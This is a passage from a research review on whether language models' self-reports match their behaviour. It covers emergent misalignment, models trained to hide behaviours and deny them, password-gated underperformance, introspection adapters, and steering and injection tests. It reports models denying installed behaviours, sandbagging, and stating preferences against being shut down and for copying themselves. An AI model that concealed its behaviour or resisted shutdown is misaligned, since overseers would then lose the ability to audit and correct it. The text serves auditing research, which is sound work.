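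Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately by giving them the correct weights for half the characters. When tested on the other half, the correlations rose to .74 and .75. For 100 new characters with untrained preferences, they rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. This second improvement is harder to interpret, because untrained preferences are likely to be conventional and another model might guess them well. The researchers also estimated these preferences from choices made before the training in reporting, which may itself have changed the choices.

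It is also debatable whether the weights are facts about the model. They are Macbeth's, and the model may have learned them as it would learn any other character's tastes. Its choices and its reports could both draw on what it had learned about Macbeth, so the reports need not depend on observing its own decision-making. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. Atkinson and colleagues have investigated this question by examining the internal states of similar models.

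### Self-assessments after harmful training

Researchers can also reverse a disposition they have installed, which gives a further check on the self-reports. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used emergent misalignment, an effect in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model harmful in general. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

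To measure behaviour, they gave each model 320 prompts that invited abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice. To get a self-assessment, they asked each model in several formats whether it was, for example, harmless or harmful. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows averages over the three sizes.

| Stage | Harmfulness of replies | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
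| After correct trivia answers | .43 | .14 |
| After insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| After secure code | .24 | .23 |

The original models averaged .07 for harmfulness and rated themselves close to zero on misaligned traits. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was .79.

Part of this result has a simpler explanation. A model trained to answer questions wrongly may also answer "are you harmless or harmful?" wrongly. It would then call itself harmful because "harmless" used to be the right answer, not because it had become harmful. The models trained on insecure code were not trained to give wrong answers to questions, so their smaller shift is better evidence that self-reports follow behaviour.

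The recovery from the trivia training is more worrying. The largest model's harmfulness fell from .80 to .18. The two smaller models no longer described themselves as very harmful, but their harmfulness still averaged about .55. An auditor relying on their self-assessments would have concluded that the retraining had worked. The measures don't match exactly, because Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, while the questions asked what the model was like overall. A model that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful could reasonably give itself a low harmfulness score.

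### Training that states facts about the model

In all these experiments, researchers show the model a behaviour and then ask it for a description. They have also done the reverse, training a model on a description and then watching what it does.

Hao and Ho's models, for example, learned only what the word "I" referred to. Models that identified with their running process became 52 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to end that process. The increase was 24 points for models that identified with their preferences and 8 for those that identified with their goal. The models became more likely to accept most changes to attributes they did not identify with, so the training had not made them more resistant to change in general. Models with an identity that could exist in several places approved copying themselves in 42 to 53 per cent of answers, up from 15 per cent before training.

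Hao and Ho measured behaviour through answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions. They describe these answers as stated preferences and did not observe any model trying to protect or copy itself. A model that has learned "I end when these weights are deleted" could answer by drawing the obvious inference from that description, so it is uncertain whether the description would also change what the model does during a task.

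In another experiment, researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 held a particular belief and that the belief was false. One set said that Qwen3 was mistaken about an obscure point of biochemistry. After training, the model attributed this mistake to Qwen3 whichever name the system prompt gave it. It made the mistake itself mostly when the prompt said it was Qwen3, and less often when the prompt said it was Claude. It repeated a mistake much less often if the mistake could hurt a user, as with a false belief about when a toxic gas can form. When the researchers put documents in the context window instead of training on them, the model attributed the belief to Qwen3 but did not act on it. So a model can accept a description of itself without behaving as described. A system prompt naming Qwen3 may also work as an instruction to play a role, which would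 explain some of the difference between the names.

Some training text falls between showing a disposition and describing it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected a single belief about the self, such as being incapable or being worthy, but rarely named it. After training, the models chose replies that fitted this belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, including in kinds of question that the training had not covered. Their behaviour changed too. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even on questions they could answer.

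Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a man called Sam. This framing shifted Llama-3.1-8B towards the belief by 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 when the sentences were the model's own replies. Judgements about other people shifted by about as much as judgements about the self. As in Betley and colleagues' example of the friend Lucy, a researcher who had asked only about "you" would have mistaken a general change for a change in self-image.

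Training a model on examples of a behaviour can be compared directly with training it on descriptions only if both teach the same behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods to teach 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and deferring to users. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some versions learned from 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. Both methods produced the behaviour, and both kinds of model often admitted to it when asked.

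### A crossed design

A researcher can combine descriptions and demonstrations of a disposition in one experiment to separate what a model remembers about itself from how it behaves. Suppose the model Heron gives in to 40 objections out of 100 but says that it gives in to 5. The researcher trains one group of copies on documents that state how often Heron gives in, without quoting any conversations. A second group is trained on transcripts of Heron giving in or standing firm, without commentary. A third group gets documents and transcripts that agree, and a fourth gets documents that contradict the transcripts. The researcher then asks every copy how often it would give in, and counts how often it does.

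| Training | If report and behaviour have separate sources | If they share a source | If the report is a stock answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents say it often gives in | Report rises, behaviour stays at 40 | Both rise, or neither does | Report stays at 5 |
| Transcripts show it often giving in | Report stays at 5, behaviour rises | Both rise | Report stays at 5, behaviour rises |
| Documents and transcripts both say often | Both rise | Both rise | Report stays at 5, behaviour rises |
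| **Documents say often, transcripts show rarely** | **Report rises, behaviour falls** | **Both move the same way** | **Report stays at 5, behaviour falls** |

Training on documents and transcripts that agree can't show whether report and behaviour have separate sources, because both accounts predict the same result. The accounts predict different results when the documents and transcripts conflict. The reverse conflict, in which documents call Heron steadfast and transcripts show it giving in, would be less useful here because Heron's report is already so low that it could hardly fall further.

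Real results will probably lie between these extremes, so it helps to measure how much each kind of text moves each probe. Let *x* be 1 if the documents say that Heron often gives in, −1 if they say that it rarely does, and 0 if there are no documents. Let *y* do the same for the transcripts. Then, roughly,

report = *r*₀ + *αx* + *βy*

behaviour = *b*₀ + *γx* + *δy*

If the report is a stock answer, neither the documents nor the transcripts change it (*α* = *β* = 0). If the report and the behaviour have fully separate sources, the transcripts don't change the report and the documents don't change the behaviour (*β* = *γ* = 0). If they have a single source, both kinds of text should move the report and the behaviour in the same proportion (*α*/*γ* = *β*/*δ*). Suppose the documents move the report by 30 points and the behaviour by 6, while the transcripts move the report by 6 and the behaviour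 by 30. The ratios are then 5 and 0.2, so the sources are largely separate.

This comparison doesn't require equal amounts of the two kinds of text. Nobody knows how many documents have the same effect as one transcript, but adding documents should increase *α* and *γ* together and leave their ratio about the same. The researcher still needs copies trained on unrelated text to control for the effects of fine-tuning itself, and should ask every copy the question about assistants in general. The researcher also has to count how often Heron gives in after training, not before.

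Existing studies cover parts of this design. Models trained on transcripts or choices alone changed how they described themselves, even though the training data contained no descriptions of them. This is evidence against the report and the behaviour having fully separate sources, and against the report being purely a stock answer. The results with documents alone show that descriptions can change behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used both transcripts and documents to train the same behaviours, and their document-trained models admitted the behaviour more readily, which suggests that descriptions affect the report more than demonstrations do. However, they scored whether a model admitted the behaviour, not whether it could say how often it would occur, so their results can't be used to estimate the four coefficients.

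The nearest case of training that agrees is a model that Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. Its developers trained it on documents describing 52 biases in the software that scores models' answers, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The match with the design is only partial because the documents described the scoring software, not the model itself.

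No study discussed here trains a model on documents that describe one disposition and transcripts that show the opposite. The Qwen3 experiment comes closest when the false belief is dangerous, because the new documents then conflict with the model's established habits. The model's statements about Qwen3 followed the documents, while its own answers mostly followed the habits, as we would expect if statements and answers had separate sources. But those habits came from the developer's original training, which also included safety training, so the experiment can't show how a model would respond to conflicting descriptions and demonstrations that were equally recent.

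### Models that act one way and deny it

Laboratories check a medical test by running it on a positive control, a sample known to contain the disease. A test for genuine conflict between self-report and behaviour likewise needs a model known to have that conflict. Researchers can make one by training a model to behave in a certain way and to deny doing so.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models admitted too much. After installing a behaviour, they therefore collected questions that had drawn a confession and trained the model to answer them without revealing anything. They did this with two methods, one of which also penalised confessions directly. Applying both methods to 14 behaviours, each taught in two ways, gave 56 models. All 56 still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, but they admitted it far less often. Penalising confessions worked better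 than training on evasive answers alone.

These models meet the lenient definition of a genuine conflict but may not meet the strict one. Their earlier confessions suggest that they once had the correct information, but the second round of training might have erased it instead of suppressing it.

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that models have the information they withhold, using five settings where models give false answers. In one, a model obeys instructions written in code but denies that there are any. It must be able to read the instructions to obey them, so it has the information it denies. They also trained models to be honest using material unrelated to the five settings. On average, honest answers rose from 27 to 52 per cent, and to 65 per cent with a prompt that encouraged honesty. The training contained no facts about the settings, so the models must already have had at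 least some of the information they were withholding.

Other evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks. One of the five models does poorly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. When the researchers had it continue the conversation as the user, it described 77 per cent of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40 per cent of its correct ones. The first figure alone therefore overstates how well the model recognised its errors.

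A positive control would make several earlier results easier to interpret. Blandfort and Pawar asked models only how many of the listed behaviours they would show, and found no sign of hidden self-knowledge. If the same technique failed on a model known to be hiding a behaviour, their finding would be very weak evidence against such knowledge. The auditor could also ask a control version of Heron for its advice to the law firm. If that advice did not reveal the control's true rate, the auditor could not rely on the same question to reveal concealment in an ordinary model. It is also useful to have a negative control, which is a model that has learned the same denials but lacks the behaviour, so its denials are true.

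Trained denial may be easier to detect than denial that arises in some other way. Wang and colleagues showed models their own statements, asked whether they were true, and used the answers to score how suspicious each statement was. A lie scored as more suspicious than an honest statement about 82 per cent of the time. The models had learned to lie in reply to certain questions, but nobody had trained them to defend the lie everywhere else.

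### Training models to report what they have learned

If a model holds information about its behaviour that its ordinary answers don't contain, extra training might make the model report it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a known behaviour. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional parameters that could be attached to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They hoped the adapter would also work on models it had never been trained with.

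They tested the adapter on Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models, and it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool they tested. However, the investigator was allowed ten guesses per attempt, and Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58 per cent for their own best tool, so the improvement may be very small. A version of the model with 52 biases described 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but its descriptions never included the general aim behind the biases, which was to get high scores from the scoring software.

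False reports are the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter often invents behaviours from its own training set when a model doesn't have any of them. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers from two models that had this behaviour, and in 15.8 per cent of answers from models that didn't. Suppose that one model in ten deliberately underperforms and an auditor gets one such answer. The probability that the model really does so is

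(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

The report is worth following up, but the model is still probably innocent.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model they examine. They compare the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data with its activity on ordinary prompts, and treat the difference as a trace of what it learned. The adapter keeps this trace active while the model answers questions about itself. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor often won't have.

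The two methods were compared on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. A question counted as a success if at least one of five answers to it described the target behaviour.

| | Task-specific adapter | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of questions with a correct report | 66% | 39% |
| Share of all answers that invented a behaviour | 29% | 59% |

The introspection adapter's success varied widely between models. It succeeded on every question for a model that slipped French phrases into its replies, but on none for a model that switched to French altogether. The figures in the table come from AI judges. When people rated a sample of the answers, the introspection adapter still invented more behaviours, but 1.3 to 1.7 times as many instead of about twice as many.

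An adapter built from the fine-tuning data might just summarise that data. To check this, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved a model at five points while it was learning, from the same dataset throughout, to answer in French whenever a trigger appeared. Before the model had properly learned the habit, at most 8 per cent of questions produced a correct report. Afterwards, more than half did. So the reports depended on what the model had learned, not only on what the data contained.

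They also tested whether the adapter could report behaviour that went beyond the training data. One model, trained only on false answers to trivia questions, had become untruthful more generally. An AI judge classified 420 of the adapter's 500 answers as describing this general tendency, and none of the introspection adapter's. Across the three models tested this way, human raters agreed with only about 30 per cent of the judge's decisions that a report was general.

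A report made with an adapter is evidence about what information the model contains, but users talk to the model without one. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3. With an adapter, the smallest model described unfamiliar behaviours correctly 37.7 per cent of the time, and the largest 77.3 per cent. Without one, all three sizes stayed below 10 per cent.

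## Experiments on the model's internal states

An auditor can match a question and a behavioural test in every respect and still not learn whether Heron's report and its behaviour depend on the same thing inside the model. If the forecast is correct, Heron may only be repeating a remembered sentence. If it is wrong, the report and the behaviour might depend on different internal states, or on one state that affects them by different routes. The question and the task might also have put the model in such different states that comparing the results means little. The answers and counts can look the same in all these cases, so researchers have to change something inside the model to tell them apart.

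### Steering both probes at once

For each token it processes, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Every layer of the network reads this list and adds to it, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. To find a direction for boldness, they run the model on bold and on cautious text, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. Steering adds that direction back while the model does something else:

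*h*′ = *h* + *ασv*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, *σ* is how much the activations normally vary along *v*, and *α* is the dose. A researcher can apply the same direction at the same dose while a model fills in a questionnaire and while it performs a task. If both outputs depend on a state that lies along this direction, both should change.

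Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tried this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. The tasks were Han's card game and a version of the balloon game from Frey's study, in which the model said in advance how many times it would pump. One questionnaire was the Big Five Inventory, which never mentions risk. The researchers combined its five scores into a profile typical of human risk-takers, including high extraversion and low conscientiousness. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horses. The researchers ran the questionnaires and tasks in separate sessions, which prevented the priming the same team had found in its questionnaire experiments.

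The researchers built directions from four kinds of material: instructions to take or avoid risk in the task, the model's own choices in the task, descriptions of a risk-taking person, and Big Five descriptions that leave risk out. They steered each model towards the risky end and towards the cautious end, and took the difference between the results as the effect. Random directions also disturb a model a little, so they measured every effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

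| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions (risk-taking or Big Five) | Clear in 0 of 40 cells (medians 0.7 and 0.4) | Clear in 31 of 40 cells (medians 6.6 and 8.9) |
| The model's own choices | Clear in 16 of 16 cells (median 42.1) | Weak and inconsistent (median 1.8) |
| Task instructions | Clear in 11 of 16 cells (median 6.2) | Clear in 24 of 32 cells (medians 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT) |

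Steering models along the trait directions made them describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks, and steering along the directions from the models' own choices did nearly the reverse. Making the steering up to eight times stronger didn't change this pattern. Weak steering doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers put the same trait descriptions in a system prompt, which usually moved the models much further than steering did, self-reports still changed far more than behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to push reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions, and succeeded in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

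The balloon results are less certain than the card results because the models rarely answered the balloon question with just a number. The researchers read the models' choices from the probabilities of the valid answers, which made up only about 4 per cent of the total probability for the balloon, compared with 98 per cent for the cards.

### What the directions carry

Task instructions were the only source that shifted both outputs, so they were the best candidate for a shared disposition. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible combines a request for a large number with a request for boldness. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve control directions from surface features such as quantity, wording and response format. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards, with no mention of gain, loss or risk in either. Steering with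 this direction shifted the model's play in the card game more than steering with the full command to take risks (2.9 against 1.9).

They then subtracted from each steering direction whatever it shared with these controls. For a single control direction *q* of length 1, the result is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*q*)*q*

where *v*·*q* measures how far *v* points along *q*. After this subtraction, the task instructions kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour (interval 18 to 47), and at no dose did the remainder clearly exceed the effect of random directions. Quantity cues accounted for most of the loss. On self-report, the task instructions kept about two thirds of their effect.

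This control may be too strict, because taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards. A direction that stands for "many cards" could be part of the risk-taking and not merely a shortcut to it. So the result removes the best evidence for a general disposition behind both outputs, but it doesn't show that the lost 68 per cent was unrelated to risk.

The directions built from the models' own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect, but they transferred poorly between tasks. A direction built from one task kept only 7 per cent of its effect on the other, so it can't represent a general willingness to take risks. The researchers built it by comparing card games in which a model chose many cards with games in which it chose few, and a sensible model chooses more cards when the odds are good. Steering may therefore have made the odds seem better. A model that chooses more cards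 for that reason hasn't become any bolder, and has no reason to answer a personality questionnaire differently.

### A model that learned to report its choices

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a case in which the question and the choices concern the same thing. They used Plunkett and colleagues' training task, in which a model learns invented characters' preferences from choices alone. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated .82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only about .25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. This gave the researchers two versions of one model that chose similarly well, but one described its choices much more accurately than the other.

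To find out what had changed, they removed the effects of training from one layer after another. The later version responded to removals five or six layers earlier in the network than the other version did. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for later layers to put it into words. They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which reported poorly when training could change all 40 layers. Its reports were much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only the later layers never produced comparable accuracy.

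When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32B model reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, even when its immediate answers were poor. This fits the explanation above, because each word of written reasoning passes through all the layers again, which may give the early layers access to information that training had stored too late in the network. But they tested written reasoning on only one training run.

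To compare choosing and reporting directly, they used attribution patching, which estimates how much each component of a network contributes to an output. They turned up a small trained adapter from off to fully on and traced the resulting changes in the model's predictions back to the adapter's parts. Each part then had one score for choosing and another for reporting. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of scores, their similarity is

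(*a*·*b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

This equals 1 if both tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions, and is close to 0 if they rely on unrelated ones.

Atkinson and colleagues calculated this similarity for 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was attached to the early version of the model and the other to the late version. Average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of .26 (interval .16 to .36). Attribution patching only estimates causal effects, so they also ran each task with only the parts that mattered most for the other task switched on. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

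The scores of the two groups overlap, so we can't conclude from a low score that a particular model's report is wrong. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is right but doesn't depend on how it chooses. The comparison is also weakened by a difference in training, because all the accurate adapters were on one version of the model and all the inaccurate ones were on another that had trained for a different length of time. Longer training might make the computations more similar whether or not the reports are accurate. Within the early version alone, the computations were more similar for characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately, but the correlation was only .20 (interval .01 to .38).

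Even strong similarity wouldn't show whether the model observes itself choosing or only looks up a character's stored tastes twice, once to choose and once to report. Looking them up could be enough for an auditor, because a change in the stored tastes should then change both the choices and the report.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Kocielnik and colleagues found mostly separate directions, while Atkinson and colleagues found shared computations. But the models in Kocielnik's steering study had no special training in the tasks, and the questionnaires covered personality or activities such as gambling and extreme sports. Atkinson's models had been trained at length on one kind of choice and were asked for the weights behind those same choices.

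Size may also matter. In Atkinson's experiments, the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Among the Gemma 4 models, only the 31B version learned to report accurately, and not in every training run. Every model in the steering study was about the size of those that failed. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 32B model also reported poorly early in its training.

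The two sets of results are compatible, because ordinary training may leave self-description and behaviour only loosely connected, and further training on a narrow set of choices may connect them in a large enough model. Steering Atkinson's early and late versions of the 32B model with a direction built from their choices could test this. If training created the connection, the direction should change the late version's self-reports much more than the early version's.

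### Whether a report depends on the state it describes

Lindsey tested causal dependence more directly, by putting a known concept, rather than a disposition, into a model and asking about it. To get a direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on a request to talk about the word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this direction to Claude's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. The same injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

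These reports must therefore have depended on the injection in some way, although Claude missed it about four times in five. It is less clear whether they depended on it in the right way. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett treat the two parts of Claude's answer differently. Naming the concept is weak evidence, because a direction for bread can make a model talk about bread whether or not it has registered anything unusual. Reporting an injection is stronger evidence, because bread has nothing to do with being injected.

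A commenter on the post pointed out that a steered model might also say "yes" without detecting its internal state, because "yes" leads to the topic that steering favours. Lindsey checked this by inviting Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, so that "no" led to the topic just as easily. Claude still detected 18 per cent of 50 injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) went further and penalised any mention of a concept. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, still detected injections at moderate rates with no false alarms.

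The same paper gives a reason to doubt a model's "no". Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and this training may also teach them to deny having internal states. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The model had evidently been denying many injections it could detect.

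Steering with Kocielnik's trait directions changed what the models reported about their risk-taking but did not change the risk-taking itself. This is how a bypass can look when researchers also measure behaviour. A study that measured only the self-reports could have concluded that steering had changed the disposition and that the models had reported the change accurately.

### Reading the answer off the input

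A model can also appear to report an internal state when the answer is available from the text in front of it. Singh and colleagues found this problem in experiments where researchers divide sentences into two groups by the activations they produce in a model, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on representations of the words from before the model's first layer, so it had no access to later processing, and it did at least as well as the model. When they grouped the sentences along an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the more common label.

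Singh and colleagues also added a condition to Lindsey's test, using open models because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations. In this condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought here too. When the researchers added "manipulation by the prompt" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. That would fit *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which Singh and colleagues cite for evidence that models can notice an injection without being able to identify the concept.

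Some evidence suggests that Claude doesn't simply confuse an injected concept with text. When Lindsey injected a concept while Claude was reading an unrelated sentence, Claude could often both name the concept and copy the sentence correctly. But that experiment didn't include a prompt designed to make the model behave oddly, so it doesn't fully answer Singh's objection.

The objection is weaker against the two studies of choices. Atkinson's characters had random preferences that appeared in neither prompt, so the model couldn't have inferred them from the input. In the steering study, the prompts stayed the same and only the activations changed. The objection is stronger against self-prediction tests that lack controls for general knowledge.

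Singh and colleagues also argue that passing all these tests wouldn't establish introspection in their strict sense. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became large enough would detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own states. This objection matters for claims about self-awareness, but it matters less to an auditor, as long as the model reports alterations when they occur and not otherwise.

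Developers may be able to train models to give more dependable reports of this kind. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their own processing that are hard to guess from the text. In one task, the model had to say which of 256 specialised subnetworks a certain layer had ranked highest for a certain word. Geiping found that models could learn to do this without losing other abilities. However, these facts concern a single moment of processing, so the method may not extend to reports of how often a model behaves in a certain way.

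### Two dispositions, two routes or the wrong tasks

The steering results may mean that taking risks and describing oneself as a risk-taker are two separate dispositions. The directions that changed one output were nearly at right angles to those that changed the other. When Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted the other group's directions, the effects they tested kept between 92 and 102 per cent of their size. But the angles alone are weak evidence of separate dispositions, because directions at right angles can produce the same behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a search that found more than 800 directions, all at right angles to one another, each of which made a model write code.

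The effects on the outputs are better evidence than the angles. Dunn and Kirsner's objection that a single process can produce a double dissociation still applies. But a single hidden quantity with which both outputs rise could produce these results only if one output responded solely to steering towards risk and the other solely to steering towards caution.

The results are easier to reconcile with a single disposition that affects self-reports and behaviour by separate routes. Kocielnik and colleagues steered the middle layers, mostly from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network. If the disposition formed earlier and the routes had already separated, steering could change either output alone. The routes may also meet again later. Removing related directions from the model's activations throughout the network shrank the effects much more than removing them only from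 the steering direction. Effects on behaviour fell to 61 per cent for task instructions and 40 per cent for the models' own choices, and the effects of trait descriptions on self-report fell to between 32 and 38 per cent. Some of that loss may come from damage to whatever the model uses to produce a numerical answer, so it isn't clear evidence of a shared disposition.

The choice of tasks explains at least as much. Neither questionnaire has an item on how many cards or pumps the model would choose, so by the correspondence rule the questionnaires and tasks were not matched probes. The directions built from the models' choices hardly carried over from the card task to the balloon task, so it is unsurprising that neither task shares a direction with a personality inventory. Frey's risk tasks also agreed poorly with one another in people. The steering results are therefore strong evidence against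 using a trait questionnaire to predict how these models will gamble, but much weaker evidence about whether a model's forecast of a specific act shares a source with the act.

An auditor could test such a forecast on Heron by building a steering direction from conversations in which it gave in to an objection and conversations in which it held firm. They would apply the direction while objecting to Heron's correct answers, and again in separate sessions while asking how many such answers out of 100 it would abandon. If steering raises the measured rate from 40 to 70 in 100 but Heron's forecast stays at 5, the forecast doesn't depend on whatever the steering changed. If the forecast rises to 35, it becomes more likely that the forecast and the behaviour share a source, but the auditor has to rule out other explanations. Steering might raise every number Heron gives, so the auditor should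 also ask for an unrelated one, such as how many days in 100 are rainy in Bergen. Steering might also change Heron's view of assistants in general, which the generic-subject control would reveal. Outside auditors can't run this test on most commercial assistants, because it requires access to the model's activations.
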